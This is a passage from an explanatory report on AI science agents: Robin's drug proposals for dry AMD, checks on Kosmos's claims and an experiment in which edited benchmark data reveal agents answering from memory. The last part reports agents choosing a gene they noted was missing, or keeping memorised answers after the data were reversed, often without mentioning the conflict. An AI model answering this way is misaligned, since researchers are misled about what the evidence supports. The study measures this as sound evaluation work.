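When the *Nature* paper came out, FutureHouse put more emphasis on another compound, KL001, which activates cryptochrome, a protein in the cell's daily clock. In a May 2026 update to their announcement, Rodriques and colleagues write that Robin proposed increasing phagocytosis by adjusting this clock. They add that nobody has used KL001 in humans or proposed it for AMD, and that, as far as they know, the mechanism is a new proposal too. The update doesn't mention ripasudil.

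KL001 had already appeared before 2026, in the preprint's table of doses at 50 micromolar, but Ghareeb and Chang don't discuss it in their account of the results. Part of ripasudil's appeal was that doctors already use it in the eye and know a good deal about its safety. KL001 is more novel, but it has no record of human use.

The update also reports validation in primary human RPE stem cells. This is a useful addition because primary cells come directly from tissue and usually resemble it more closely than a long-established cell line does. Rodriques and colleagues don't specify which compounds they tested in these cells, how many donors the cells came from or how large the effects were.

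### How much of the work people did

Robin relied on people more than the original announcement implies. The announcement credits it with producing every hypothesis, choice of experiment, data analysis and main figure on its own, but people chose the disease, decided how many drugs to test, set the doses, replaced the eye-cell fragments with beads and did all the laboratory work. They also matched the RNA sequences to the human genome before Finch received them, and tidied Finch's plots for publication.

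They also told Finch which control well to use when setting cut-offs for the flow cytometry data, recommended a way to exclude debris and dead cells, and instructed it to correct for differences between plates. Ghareeb and Chang acknowledge that Finch relies heavily on prompts written by experts. Robin did, however, supply the central idea by choosing both the process to target and the drugs that might affect it.

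Clinical Laboratory International quotes an estimate from the *Nature* paper that Robin reduces the "cognitive labour" of a discovery cycle from around 900 hours to less than two. The estimate depends on how long people would have taken to do the same reading and analysis, which is hard to check. Robin also doesn't make the laboratory work any faster.

### How far each claim is confirmed

FutureHouse built Robin and also ran these experiments, which reach only the third of the five levels set out earlier, the laboratory experiment.

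| Claim | Strongest check | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Y-27632 increases phagocytosis in RPE cells | Cell experiment by the developer, consistent with earlier work by other groups | Evidence from patients |
| Ripasudil increases phagocytosis in RPE cells | Cell experiment by the developer; a human analyst confirmed the direction of the effect but not Finch's estimate of its size | Replication by another group, matched doses |
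| Y-27632 increases *ABCA1* activity | RNA experiment by the developer on six samples | Replication, and a test of whether the change matters |
| KL001 increases phagocytosis through the cell's clock | Cell experiment by the developer | Replication by another group |
| Ripasudil or KL001 treats dry AMD | None | Animal studies and clinical trials |

The best-supported claim in the table is also the least new, because other groups had studied Y-27632 in RPE cells before Robin existed. The claim in the last row matters most to patients but has no direct evidence. Ghareeb and Chang nevertheless say in their abstract that they identified "a novel treatment" for dry AMD. They had shown only that a drug made one cell line take up more beads over three hours, whereas the disease develops over years.

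By December 2026, no group appears to have announced an independent replication of the ripasudil result, an animal study prompted by it, or a trial of the drug in dry AMD, though a small study or a newly registered trial could exist without much publicity. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the press release for the *Nature* paper, includes the researchers' caution that the treatments would need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

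### Was the idea new?

Ghareeb and Chang claim that nobody had proposed ripasudil for dry AMD, and that Robin was the first to propose ROCK inhibitors for the disease because of their effect on phagocytosis. This claim is narrow, and earlier papers had already reported most of its parts. Schreiter, Vafia and colleagues (2020), in *A Human Retinal Pigment Epithelium-Based Screening Platform Reveals Inducers of Photoreceptor Outer*, searched for compounds that increase phagocytosis in human RPE cells. In 2021, Mao and Finnemann reported that blocking ROCK restores phagocytosis in RPE cells that lack an important receptor for it. Ghareeb and Chang cite that work, and Finnemann is a co-author of the *Nature* version.

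Researchers had also suggested ROCK inhibitors for macular degeneration, but for the wet form, in which abnormal blood vessels damage the retina. Hollanders and colleagues tested one in a model of wet AMD in 2015. Tran's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* also cites a 2017 article by Yamaguchi and colleagues on ROCK as a drug target in retinal disease.

Robin still had to connect ROCK inhibitors, phagocytosis and the dry form of the disease. Ghareeb and Chang looked for the source of the idea and found a single paper in Robin's reading that described Y-27632 improving phagocytosis in RPE cells from human donors. They cite a 2023 article by Si and colleagues, *The Role of Retinal Pigment Epithelial Cells in Age-Related Macular Degeneration: Phagocytosis and Autophagy*. That one article apparently covered the disease, the process and the drug, so Robin had only a small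 connection left to make.

Critics on social media called the idea obvious in retrospect. Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania who was not involved in the work, told Tran he thought the team would readily admit that anyone in the field would have recognised the hypothesis as meaningful. Andrew White, a co-founder of FutureHouse, took the criticism as a compliment because it meant people found the idea believable. He said people could debate how obvious it was, but it would help patients in the end. The team maintained that nobody else had proposed the idea and that it would have been very difficult to find without their agents.

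Hindsight does make ideas look easier than they were, and apparently nobody else made the proposal in the four years after the 2021 paper, which counts in Robin's favour. But that may be because specialists have more plausible ideas than they can test. White's point about patients assumes that the drug works, which nobody has shown yet. His team conceded that the discovery was no "move 37", a reference to a startling move by the Go program AlphaGo.

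Olivier Elemento of Weill Cornell Medicine took a similar view in a commentary published with the *Nature* paper. According to Clinical Laboratory International, he judged that the validated hypotheses from Robin and Google's Co-Scientist largely recombine facts already in the literature. That can still be useful, since many repurposed drugs came from connections that researchers could have made years earlier. KL001 may be the more original proposal, but so far the claim that it is new comes from its developers.

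Robin doesn't reliably screen out known treatments by itself. Its instructions were to propose compounds that were new for the disease. But when Ghareeb and Chang had it propose ten drugs for each of ten other diseases, its third choice for glaucoma was ripasudil, which is already a glaucoma drug. They report no experiments on any of the hundred proposals.

### The test scores of Robin's parts

Ghareeb and Chang give no test score for Robin as a whole. For its parts, they cite two earlier papers without repeating the scores. Crow and Falcon are based on PaperQA2, a 2024 literature agent that they describe as finding and summarising information at expert level. Finch first appeared in the paper that introduced BixBench, when frontier agents could answer only about a fifth of the benchmark's open questions. Ghareeb and Chang don't name Finch's base model, so even a published BixBench score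 for Finch might be for a different system from the one that analysed Robin's data.

Parts of the work did resemble these tests. Comparing gene activity between treated and untreated cells is a typical BixBench exercise, and Finch used DESeq2, a program also used in some of the BixBench reference analyses. FutureHouse had built PaperQA2 for the kind of searches Crow ran. The ability to do such searches may have mattered most, because the ROCK idea seems to have depended on finding one article.

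Neither kind of test evaluates the decision to pursue phagocytosis over nine other mechanisms or the decision to rank Y-27632 near the top of 30 drugs. Claude's agreement with the experts is the closest thing to a score for those choices, but it measures whether specialists would have liked the same proposals.

The ripasudil measurement shows how an answer can fail a test but still be useful in a research project. If the human analyst's 1.75 had been the reference answer to a BixBench question, Finch's 7.5 would have scored zero. The error mattered much less in the project, because both analyses found an increase and the researchers only needed to know which drug to study next. It would matter a great deal if someone were using the measurement to choose a patient's dose.

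## What did Kosmos find, and how have its claims held up?

Kosmos analyses data that scientists have already collected, so its findings depend even more than Robin's on getting the analysis right. Edison Scientific, a company spun out of FutureHouse, released it in November 2025 and announced seven discoveries. Scientists who checked a sample of its statements upheld about four in five overall, but fewer than three in five of its interpretations of results. The best-supported of the new discoveries also appears in other researchers' data. Laboratory tests of the new claims were still under way at the time of the announcement.

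### How a run works

A scientist starts a run by giving Kosmos a dataset and a research objective. Kosmos then works in cycles, as Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Kosmos*. In each cycle, it gives up to ten tasks to copies of two agents, one that writes code to analyse data and one that searches the literature. It adds summaries of their results to a structured store, which Edison calls a world model, and uses the store to choose the next tasks. A run lasts up to 12 hours. On average, it uses the data-analysis agent 166 times and the literature agent 36 times, and the agents execute 42,000 lines of code and read 1,500 papers in total.

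The shared store gets around the limit on how much text a language model can take in at once. *Kosmos*, the company's announcement (Rodriques and Hinks, 2025), explains that agents like Robin could take only so many steps before they reached that limit. With the store, a result from an early cycle can lead to an analysis much later, even though no single agent has seen all the work in between.

Kosmos finishes by writing three or four reports in which every statement links to the code or paper behind it. A reader can trace a mistake to its origin, but finding the mistake still takes an expert. Each reported discovery contains about 25 claims, drawn from eight or nine agent runs. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that no automated method can reliably judge whether a claim is accurate, new and important.

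People also do much of the work. Kosmos did best with clean, clearly labelled data. It could handle only about 5 GB and did poorly with raw sequencing files, so it would have struggled with many tasks in BixBench3, which Edison later built from such files. Some objectives came with detailed instructions. In a project on solar cells, the scientists told Kosmos that it had previously miscalculated one measure of performance, and specified which values to use instead. In a project on Alzheimer's disease, the scientists compared the reports from cycles 8 and 35 and found that the earlier one had a more coherent narrative. They wrote new titles and summaries for the discoveries in that report, and generated the final report from those.

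### The accuracy study

To measure accuracy, Mitchener and colleagues chose three reports they considered representative and asked expert scientists to check 102 statements from them. They published the percentages for each type of statement, and only one set of counts fits those percentages.

| Type of statement | Supported | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% | 74% to 92% |
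| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% | 64% to 92% |
| Interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% | 36% to 77% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% | 71% to 86% |

The intervals are too narrow because they treat the statements as independent. If an agent mixes up two groups of mice early in a run, several later statements in the same report will also be wrong. Suppose each report supplied 34 statements, with a correlation of only 0.05 between statements from the same report. The 102 statements would then provide about as much information as 38 independent ones, and the interval for the overall figure would widen to roughly 64% to 89%.

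For a data-analysis statement, the expert tried to reproduce the result with new code, without looking at Kosmos's code. For a literature statement, the expert looked for papers that supported it. These are good checks, but experts could answer "unsure", and Mitchener and colleagues reviewed those answers. If a statement was unclear, they clarified it or supplied more information and asked for a definite verdict. This probably raised the score somewhat, since an ordinary user has to work with the unclear version. Mitchener and colleagues call the experts independent, but they credit ten co-authors with evaluating Kosmos's output and don't specify who rated these statements.

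To judge an interpretation, the experts instead read a summary of the relevant results, assumed that it was correct, and decided whether Kosmos had drawn a reasonable inference from it. In one summary, polyunsaturated fats made up 31.0% of one class of membrane lipid in mice whose brains had cooled and 30.0% in mice kept warm. Kosmos interpreted this as a change in the membranes that could help them keep working in the cold. The expert rejected the inference because the untreated mice fell in between, at 30.6%, and because such a small shift might make no difference to a membrane.

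Interpretations were the smallest class in the study, but a discovery depends on them. A correlation between two genes only becomes a finding about a disease when someone works out what it means. The true accuracy of interpretations may be lower than 57.9%, because the experts assumed that the underlying results were right. If an interpretation relies on one data-analysis result, and Kosmos gets 85.5% of those right, the chance that both are right is about 49.5%, assuming the two kinds of error are unrelated.

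Mitchener and colleagues suggest that Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones, and report that its claims are often too strong. They add that the study doesn't show whether Kosmos chose the analyses most likely to produce new findings. Benchmarks such as BixBench mostly grade answers to data-analysis questions, and data analysis is what Kosmos does best.

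### The seven discoveries

Each of the seven discoveries came from a single run. For at least three of them, Mitchener and colleagues had also made preliminary runs, but they don't say how many. The results of those runs varied with how they had prepared the data. In their abstract, they count three discoveries as reproductions of human findings and four as novel contributions. In their more detailed classification, two of those four add support to existing findings, one is a new method, and only the last is a new discovery that human researchers had missed.

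| Claim | Already known | What Kosmos added | Checks reported in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Cooling a mouse's brain mainly alters nucleotide metabolism | The same finding, in a manuscript then unpublished | An attempt to rule out another explanation, which the data could not settle | Comparison with the human analysis of the same data |
| 2. Humidity during heating largely determines whether perovskite solar cells work | The same finding, in a 2025 preprint | Current falls as solvent vapour increases | The original researchers confirmed the new relationship in a subset of their devices |
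| 3. Neurons' connection counts follow a log-normal distribution across species | The same finding, in a 2025 preprint | Little | Comparison with the preprint |
| 4. More of the protein SOD2 in the blood may reduce scarring of the heart | A correlation in people, and a role for SOD2 in mice | Genetic evidence that SOD2 is a cause | Human analysis of the same data |
| 5. A gene variant may protect against type 2 diabetes by changing the activity of *SSR1* | The variant's association with diabetes | A proposed mechanism | Public databases on gene regulation |
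| 6. In Alzheimer's disease, neurons lose certain structural proteins faster after the protein tau builds up | The loss of these proteins | An estimate of when the loss speeds up, and a method for making it | Repeat analyses; other data confirm the loss but not its timing |
| 7. Ageing neurons in a vulnerable brain region may display a signal that gets them destroyed | The signal and its effect | The link to this region and to ageing | Independent data from mice and people |

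The first three resemble reproduction tests, each with one task chosen by the developer. Kosmos did very well on the cooled brains. Nine of its top fifteen metabolites (small molecules that cells make or use) were also in the human team's top fifteen, and its estimates of how much the metabolites changed were almost identical to the team's. The team had not yet published, so Kosmos could not have looked up the answer.

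The neuron result is less convincing. The preprint was already public, so Kosmos's language models may have been trained on it, though a rerun with older models reproduced the main results. Mitchener and colleagues compared Kosmos's fitted values for the number of partners per neuron with the preprint's, after dropping two of the eight datasets because the fitted values were impossible. They describe the resulting correlation of 0.46 as high agreement, but with six datasets or fewer it could easily be chance.

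### SOD2 and the scarred heart

Scar tissue in the heart muscle stiffens the heart and contributes to heart failure. Scientists looked for proteins that affect this scarring by giving Kosmos public data on the genetics of blood proteins and of T1, a heart-scan measurement that rises with scarring or swelling.

The analysis used Mendelian randomisation, a method for inferring causes from genetic data. People inherit gene variants more or less at random, and some variants raise the level of SOD2 in the blood. If people with those variants also tend to have a lower T1, SOD2 is probably the cause, because illness and lifestyle can't change the variants a person is born with. The inference fails if the variants also affect the heart in some other way.

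Kosmos's instructions named the methods and the software, so it did not choose this approach. It estimated an effect of −0.231, meaning that more SOD2 goes with a lower T1, and a human analysis estimated −0.258. Each analysis found 32 proteins that passed a threshold made strict to account for testing about 1,400, and 31 were the same. Two analyses that apply the same method to the same data should agree this closely. Their agreement makes a coding error unlikely, but it can't reveal a problem with the data or the method's assumptions.

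One step, the colocalisation test, failed. This test checks whether a single variant affects both the protein and the heart measurement, because two neighbouring variants that people usually inherit together can look like one. It failed partly because the files recorded many very small p-values as zero, which led Kosmos to treat thousands of variants as the strongest signal in their region. Column names also clashed when Kosmos merged tables, and some of the information the test needs was missing. Kosmos replaced the test with fine-mapping, a related method that narrows a signal down to the variants most likely to be responsible, and got a probability of 0.9999 that SOD2 and T1 share a causal variant. The human analysis also put the probability at almost 1, so the failure did not affect the conclusion here. Without a human analysis for comparison, a user would have had to notice the failed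 step in the record of the run.

Kosmos's explanation of how the variant works has much less support. Kosmos proposed that a variant in the *SOD2* gene disrupts a binding site for miR-222, a short RNA molecule that can reduce how much protein a cell makes from a gene. But Mitchener and colleagues found no such site at that position in current prediction databases. Earlier research had shown that miR-222 binds somewhere in this part of the gene, without specifying where. Kosmos may have placed a real interaction at the wrong position.

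The novelty of the SOD2 result is also debatable. Nauffal and colleagues had reported in 2023 that SOD2 levels correlate with scarring in people, and other researchers had studied the protein's role in mouse hearts. Rodriques and Hinks count the result as novel because it adds evidence of a causal effect in humans. However, Kosmos followed a recent method by Reddy and colleagues, who were preparing their own manuscript on the subject. Mitchener and colleagues don't make clear whether the human team got its SOD2 result before Kosmos did. If it did, Kosmos reproduced unpublished work, as it did with the finding on cooled brains.

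Kosmos's more original suggestion is that SOD2 in the blood protects the heart through its effects on blood pressure and the lining of blood vessels. Most earlier evidence concerned SOD2 inside cells. In November 2025, Mitchener and colleagues wrote that laboratory experiments were under way to test the proposed mechanisms.

### Diabetes and the two brain findings

The diabetes mechanism has the weakest support of the four novel contributions. Kosmos ranked gene variants by this score:

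score = probability that the variant is causal × (1 + agreement between data types + experimental evidence)

The research objective given to Kosmos already included ranking variants by almost exactly these ingredients, so its own contribution to the score was the formula that combined them. Mitchener and colleagues nevertheless write that Kosmos devised the score without explicit instruction. They also report, as confirmation, that high-scoring variants were 3.3 times as likely as low-scoring ones to have support from experiments on protein binding. But variants get a point for that support, so part of the difference is due to how the score is calculated.

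Kosmos inferred from the top-ranked variant that a regulatory protein called ATF3 binds more strongly to the DNA and lowers the activity of *SSR1*, which reduces the risk of diabetes. The statistical evidence for ATF3 was a p-value of 0.042, from a search through several databases for any of 12 regulatory proteins. Mitchener and colleagues mention no correction for making so many comparisons, and one such result could easily be luck.

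It isn't even clear that lower *SSR1* activity would be protective. As evidence that higher activity goes with higher risk, Mitchener and colleagues cite a public database in which the association has a score of −7.2. In this kind of analysis, a negative score normally means that higher activity goes with lower risk. They also cite a 2025 article in the *Journal of Clinical Investigation*, according to which a deficiency of TRAPα, the protein that *SSR1* encodes, impairs insulin production. That would seem to make diabetes more likely. There may be a good explanation, but they don't discuss the conflict.

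The Alzheimer's finding concerns proteins of the extracellular matrix, the material that surrounds and supports cells. Human researchers had already found that neurons lose these proteins as tau builds up. To estimate when this loss occurs, Kosmos averaged the levels of ten of the proteins and fitted a line with a bend to samples ordered by how much tau they contained. The bend came at 0.58 on a scale where neurons become tau-positive at around 0.5, so the loss seems to accelerate after tau accumulates.

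This is a sensible way to look for a sequence of events, but the samples come from ten people who had died and each neuron was measured only once, so the order is inferred from differences between neurons. In a separate dataset, neurons with tau tangles had lower activity in the matrix genes than neurons without them. This confirms the loss, but a comparison between groups can't show where the trend changes slope.

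The seventh claim has the best support. It concerns the entorhinal cortex, where some of the first damage in Alzheimer's disease appears. Flippases are enzymes that help keep certain fats on the inner side of a cell's membrane. When one of these fats, phosphatidylserine, reaches the outside, it prompts immune cells called microglia to engulf the cell. Kosmos found that ageing entorhinal neurons in mice had lower activity in ten flippase genes, while microglia had higher activity in genes for engulfing cells. It proposed that these neurons become vulnerable because they display phosphatidylserine on their outer surface.

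Mouse data from another research group showed the same pattern, but more weakly. In human brain samples, flippase activity in the entorhinal cortex was lower at an early stage of Alzheimer's disease than in brains without Alzheimer's changes in that region. It was not lower in a region that the disease reaches later. These results match the hypothesis except in the size of the effect, and they meet the second level of confirmation, support in independent data.

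The check has a weakness because Mitchener and colleagues ran it with Edison's own data-analysis agent and included the claim being tested in the prompt. All five runs on the second mouse dataset supported the claim, as did four of five on the human data. But runs of the same agent can share a mistake, and outsiders writing their own code would provide a better test. Gene activity is also only indirect evidence for the proposed mechanism. Nobody had yet reported measuring whether these neurons display more phosphatidylserine or whether microglia engulf them. Rodriques and Hinks wrote in November 2025 that Edison was testing this discovery and others in the laboratory.

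### Evidence since the announcement

Six months later, *How We Built Kosmos* (White, Skarlinski and colleagues, 2026) described a substantially different product and gave no results from those experiments. Kosmos is now a code-writing agent that discusses a project with its users and accepts corrections along the way, whereas the original took one prompt and worked alone. The 79.4% accuracy figure and the seven discoveries come from the original version, so the new version's error rate may be higher or lower.

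White and colleagues also report that several drug companies use Kosmos, and Edison Scientific has announced an agreement to deploy it across Pfizer's research and development. These companies evidently expect Kosmos to be useful, but neither statement describes a Kosmos finding that a customer has confirmed.

A small outside audit in radiation biology, *When AI Does Science* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2025), tested three hypotheses that Kosmos had generated from public datasets by comparing the genes Kosmos chose with random ones. Radiation changes the activity of many genes at once, so almost any group of genes may show some relationship with the outcome. If random genes do as well as those Kosmos chose, the relationship is no evidence for its choice in particular.

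| Kosmos's claim | Data | Result | Random genes that did at least as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells with more active DNA-damage genes respond more strongly to radiation through the protein p53 | 4 cell lines | Correlation of −0.40 | 75.6% |
| Activity of the gene *OGT* predicts how far radiation suppresses one group of genes | 16 breast cancer cell lines | Correlation of 0.23 | 34.1% |
| Activity of the gene *CDO1* predicts how far radiation activates another group | 16 breast cancer cell lines | Correlation of 0.70 | 0.39% |
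| Twelve genes predict the return of prostate cancer after treatment | 248 patients | Concordance of 0.613 | 1.66% |

*OGT* and *CDO1* were part of the same hypothesis. Nusrat and Nusrat conclude that Kosmos produced one well-supported discovery (*CDO1*), one uncertain result (the twelve genes) and one false result (p53), though all three verdicts are open to question.

These data don't support the p53 claim, but four cell lines are too few to refute it. Even the strongest possible result, in which two rankings of four items are identical or exactly reversed, happens by chance one time in twelve. Kosmos was wrong to present a pattern in so few cell lines as an interesting discovery.

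Kosmos named *CDO1* after analysing this dataset, so the gene's high correlation there is not good evidence that it matters. Only 39 of 10,000 random genes did as well, but at that rate a search through 20,000 genes would find nearly 80 that do at least as well as *CDO1*. The gene may still matter, and testing it in other cell lines would show whether it does.

The twelve prostate cancer genes had mixed results. Their score had a concordance of 0.613, meaning that in 61.3% of pairs of patients it correctly picked the one whose cancer returned first. That is only slightly better than guessing (0.5), but better than most random gene sets. Nusrat and Nusrat also compared hazard ratios, which measure how much the risk rises with each unit of the score. They found that 37.4% of random sets did at least as well on that measure, so they called the result uncertain. The comparison may be unfair,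 because a score that barely varies between patients can have a large hazard ratio per unit, and they don't describe putting the scores on a common scale.

Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that they reused the datasets Kosmos had analysed, so even a positive verdict isn't support from independent data. Three hypotheses are also too few to establish a success rate, since one success in three is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 6% to 79%. The audit is still valuable because it evaluates whole hypotheses, while the accuracy study evaluated single statements. Even if four out of five statements in a report are right, its data may not support its conclusion.

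### Six months of work in a day

Edison's best-known claim about Kosmos is that one run does about six months of a scientist's work. The figure comes from seven scientists who had supplied research objectives and received the results of 20-cycle runs. A questionnaire asked them to imagine that their laboratory had received the data on 1 January and to estimate how long the laboratory would take to produce similar findings without AI. Their estimates averaged 6.14 months, with a standard deviation of 2.49 months. With only seven answers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.8 to 8.4 months.

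The question was about calendar time. A finding can take six months because a researcher is also teaching, writing grant applications or waiting for a colleague. A separate question covered how many full-time people would work on the project, but Mitchener and colleagues don't say whether they used the answers. It is therefore doubtful that the figure means six months of full-time work, although Rodriques and Hinks imply that it does when they compare a run to six months of a doctoral or postdoctoral scientist's work.

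Rodriques and Hinks say that the result surprised them and that such estimates are inherently suspect. They give two other reasons to believe that a run is worth months of work. The first is that each of the three findings Kosmos reproduced had taken human researchers about four months. This is better evidence because people actually did the work, but Rodriques and Hinks admit that nobody knows how much of the four months went into the finding. The human researchers also had to decide which question to ask, while Kosmos was given the question and prepared data.

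The other is a calculation from the amount of work in an average run. Rodriques and Hinks assume that a person needs 15 minutes to read a paper and two hours to do a data analysis:

(1,500 × 0.25 hours) + (166 × 2 hours) = 707 hours, or about 4.1 months

The arithmetic is right, but the estimate assumes that a person would need to read all 1,500 papers and do all 166 analyses. An expert already knows much of the literature and can often tell that an analysis isn't worth doing. If an expert could reach the same findings with a tenth of the papers and a quarter of the analyses, the work would take about 120 hours, or three weeks. The calculation measures how much work Kosmos did, so an agent that needed more papers and analyses to reach the same findings would get a higher figure.

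The scientists also rated shorter runs. By their estimates, a 20-cycle run produced about twice as much work as a 5-cycle run. Rodriques and Hinks warn that Kosmos is more likely to pursue chance correlations in longer runs, and they expect that beyond some length a run's value would start to fall.

None of the three estimates subtracts the time needed to check the output. A run produces 75 to 100 claims. At the accuracy Edison measured, 15 to 20 of them would be wrong, and nothing marks which ones. At two hours per claim, Edison's figure for a data analysis, an expert would need about a month to check them all.

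## Can an agent score well without using the evidence?

Most test graders only compare the agent's final answer with the reference answer, without the kind of checking that a Kosmos report requires. If the two match, the agent gets the point, whether it worked the answer out from the data, remembered it from a paper in its training text, or ruled out the other choices.

Recall and elimination only work when someone already knows the answer. They can't help a researcher whose question has no published answer and no list of options sure to include the right one. Robin's 30 candidate drugs, for example, came with no guarantee that any of them worked. Zhang and Li (2026, *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*) edited the data behind test questions and ran the same agents again to find out how much of a high score comes from these shortcuts.

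### Three edits to one dataset

The questions come from BAISBench, a multiple-choice suite based on published studies of gene activity in single cells. For each question, Zhang and Li preregistered a statistic that should decide the answer. A single statistic could decide only 22 of the suite's 193 discovery questions from the supplied data. For four of those, the data didn't support the suite's reference answer, which left 18 questions.

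One question asks which gene identifies endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels, in human hamstring tendon. The options are PDGFRB, TRDN, PECAM1 and PAX7, and the reference answer is PECAM1. The statistic is a gene's average activity in endothelial cells minus its average in all other cells. Zhang and Li made three edited versions of the data.

| Version | Edit | Answer the data support | Response of an agent that relies on the data |
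|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | PECAM1 | PECAM1 |
| Intact | Shuffle the cells and genes, rename cells and donors | PECAM1 | PECAM1 |
| Withdrawn | Delete PECAM1 from every file | None | A different answer, or a statement that the data can't decide |
| Reversed | Swap the values of PECAM1 and PAX7 in every cell | PAX7 | PAX7 |

They recalculated the statistic on every file to check that each edit had worked. They also had to remove signs of the edits from the files. During development, one agent detected a swap from a file name left inside a compressed file. In the final experiment, each run began in a fresh workspace without web access.

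All 16 runs on this question answered PECAM1 on the original data. After the deletion, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 wrote that "PECAM1 is not in the dataset's gene list" but still chose it as "the only option left". The suite's grader gives that answer full marks. After the swap, 11 of the 16 runs still answered PECAM1.

Zhang and Li combine these checks into one measure, evidence-grounded accuracy (EGA):

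EGA = P(correct on the original data, **and** reacts to the withdrawal, **and** follows the reversal)

An agent counts as reacting to the withdrawal if it changes its answer or reports that the data can't support one. It can report the gap, pick PECAM1 anyway and still pass this part. Opus failed because it labelled the data as partially supporting its answer. Only three of the 16 runs met all the conditions, all of them by Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. EGA was therefore 19%, while ordinary accuracy on the question was 100%.

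### Results on the 18 questions

The three Claude models, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, averaged 95% on the original data and 83% when given only the question and some background, so access to the data added 12 percentage points. Their average EGA was 41%.

| Agent | Accuracy with data | Accuracy without data | Follows reversed evidence | EGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
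| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |
| Biomni (Sonnet 5) | 100% | not measured separately | 67% | 39% |

After the withdrawal, the Claude agents still earned 77% of the available credit. In 35% of these runs, they reported that the question couldn't be answered from the data, but they still gave the reference answer in 84% of those runs because the format required them to choose an answer. After the reversal, they followed the new evidence in 61% of runs and kept the old answer in 30%. Random variation explains little of this, because their answers on the intact version matched their answers on the original data in 98% of cases, as often as answers from two runs on the same data matched each other.

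EGA probably understates how often the agents used the data. If an agent looks up the three remaining genes, sees that none is especially active in endothelial cells and picks the fourth, it has used evidence, and "partial support" is a fair description, but the run counts as a failure under EGA. The reversal is a better test because the data then favour a specific different answer. Even on that test, the agents' answers depended on the data much less than a reader would expect from a score of 95%.

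Ranking the agents by EGA instead of accuracy roughly reversed their order. Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered every question correctly but had the lowest EGA, while Haiku had the lowest accuracy and the highest EGA. This would matter to anyone choosing an agent by its test score, but it isn't statistically significant. Six agents form only 15 pairs, and without ties, 14 of those pairs would have to change order to reach the usual threshold. Two of the six also share a base model, so their results may not be independent. Part of Haiku's lead came from changing its answer after the withdrawal without reporting that anything was missing. Under a stricter version of EGA that requires such a report, every agent scored between 17% and 28%, though the order was still roughly reversed.

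### Hiding the gene names

An agent might keep the old answer because it can't analyse the data well or because it has memorised that answer. To separate these explanations, Zhang and Li took ten questions about genes and replaced every gene name with a meaningless code in both the questions and the data. The measurements stayed the same, but the agent could no longer use memorised facts about genes such as PECAM1.

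| Claude agents, ten gene questions | Real names | Hidden names |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without data | 87% | 27% |
| Accuracy with data | 94% | 91% |
| Follows reversed evidence | 58% | 93% |
| EGA | 39% | 69% |

The agents now did little better than guessing without data but almost as well as before with it, so they could do the analysis all along. The two GPT agents showed the same pattern. Elimination lost less of its effectiveness than recall did, and the agents still earned 52% of the credit after the withdrawal, compared with 79% when the names were visible.

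One comparison fits this explanation less well. Across all 18 questions, the agents followed the reversal in 62% of runs on questions they had answered correctly without data, and in 57% of runs on the others. If prior knowledge were the main obstacle, the first figure should be lower than the second. But the hidden-name experiment deserves more weight because it compares each question with itself, while this comparison is between different questions, which may differ in other ways.

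The result is encouraging for research on unfamiliar problems, where an agent has no expected answer to rely on, but less so for findings that contradict textbooks, where the agent would have to abandon a memorized answer.

### When distrusting the data is reasonable

A good scientist sometimes doubts the data. In one reversed dataset, the gene for rhodopsin, the light-sensitive protein of the eye's rod cells, appeared to be most active in cone cells. Sonnet 5 reported this, concluded that the rhodopsin column "looks mis-annotated", and answered "rods" from known biology. Its suspicion was correct, because Zhang and Li had moved the values. In a real laboratory, too, a labelling error would be a much more likely explanation than a mistake in textbook biology.

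Zhang and Li agree that such doubts can be good practice, but object that the agents doubted only evidence that contradicted the expected answer. They add that in most runs where the agent kept the old answer, it never mentioned a conflict. The agents also followed biologically ordinary reversals, such as a change in cell-type proportions, only slightly more often (67%) than reversals overall (61%).

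The missing explanations are the stronger reply, because a reader can't tell unstated distrust of the data from a failure to look at it. The agents did give some warning, though, since they claimed full support from the data in only 13% of the runs that kept the old answer, compared with 84% of those that followed the reversal. The 67% figure is weaker evidence because it rests on very few questions. The hidden-name experiment can't settle the question either, because hiding a gene's name removes both the remembered answer and the reason to distrust the data.

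So some of the 30% may reflect sound judgement by the agents. Even then, the score wouldn't be a valid measure of data analysis, because those answers would still have come from memory.

### Graders and other test suites

Changing the answer format makes it harder for agents to score well when the evidence is missing. When Zhang and Li added the option "The provided data are insufficient to determine the answer", the Claude agents never chose it on the original data. They chose it in 57% of the runs where the evidence had been withdrawn, and their credit in those runs fell from 77% to 31%. The option made less difference when the evidence was reversed, where the data still support an answer.

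Language-model judges, which many rubric tests use, at first did no better than the answer key. A judge given the original key and a record of the run usually scored an agent that ignored the reversal above one that followed it, which isn't surprising because the judge hadn't been told about the edit. When told that matching the key was not enough, the judge preferred the agent that followed the evidence about 82% of the time.

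On simulated problems, an agent can use the evidence and still score badly. On four problems from GeneBench-Pro, whose simulated data leave little to remember, the Claude agents rarely passed. In one of them, Opus estimated a difference between cases and controls as 1.87, and as −1.87 after Zhang and Li swapped the two groups. The true values were 2.40 and −2.40. Opus's estimate changed with the data as it should have, but it scored zero both times because both estimates were too far off.

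Without data, agents would probably score lower on other suites than they did on the 18 single-cell questions. Six of those questions ask about marker genes, and the Claude agents got 96% of those six right without data. An agent is much less likely to remember the number that answers an open BixBench question, let alone the whole tables that BixBench3 requires. It could still eliminate wrong options in the multiple-choice version of BixBench, which Mirror Physics used. Only a similar experiment on those suites would show how well agents can score without the data.

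### Evidence that agents collect and then ignore

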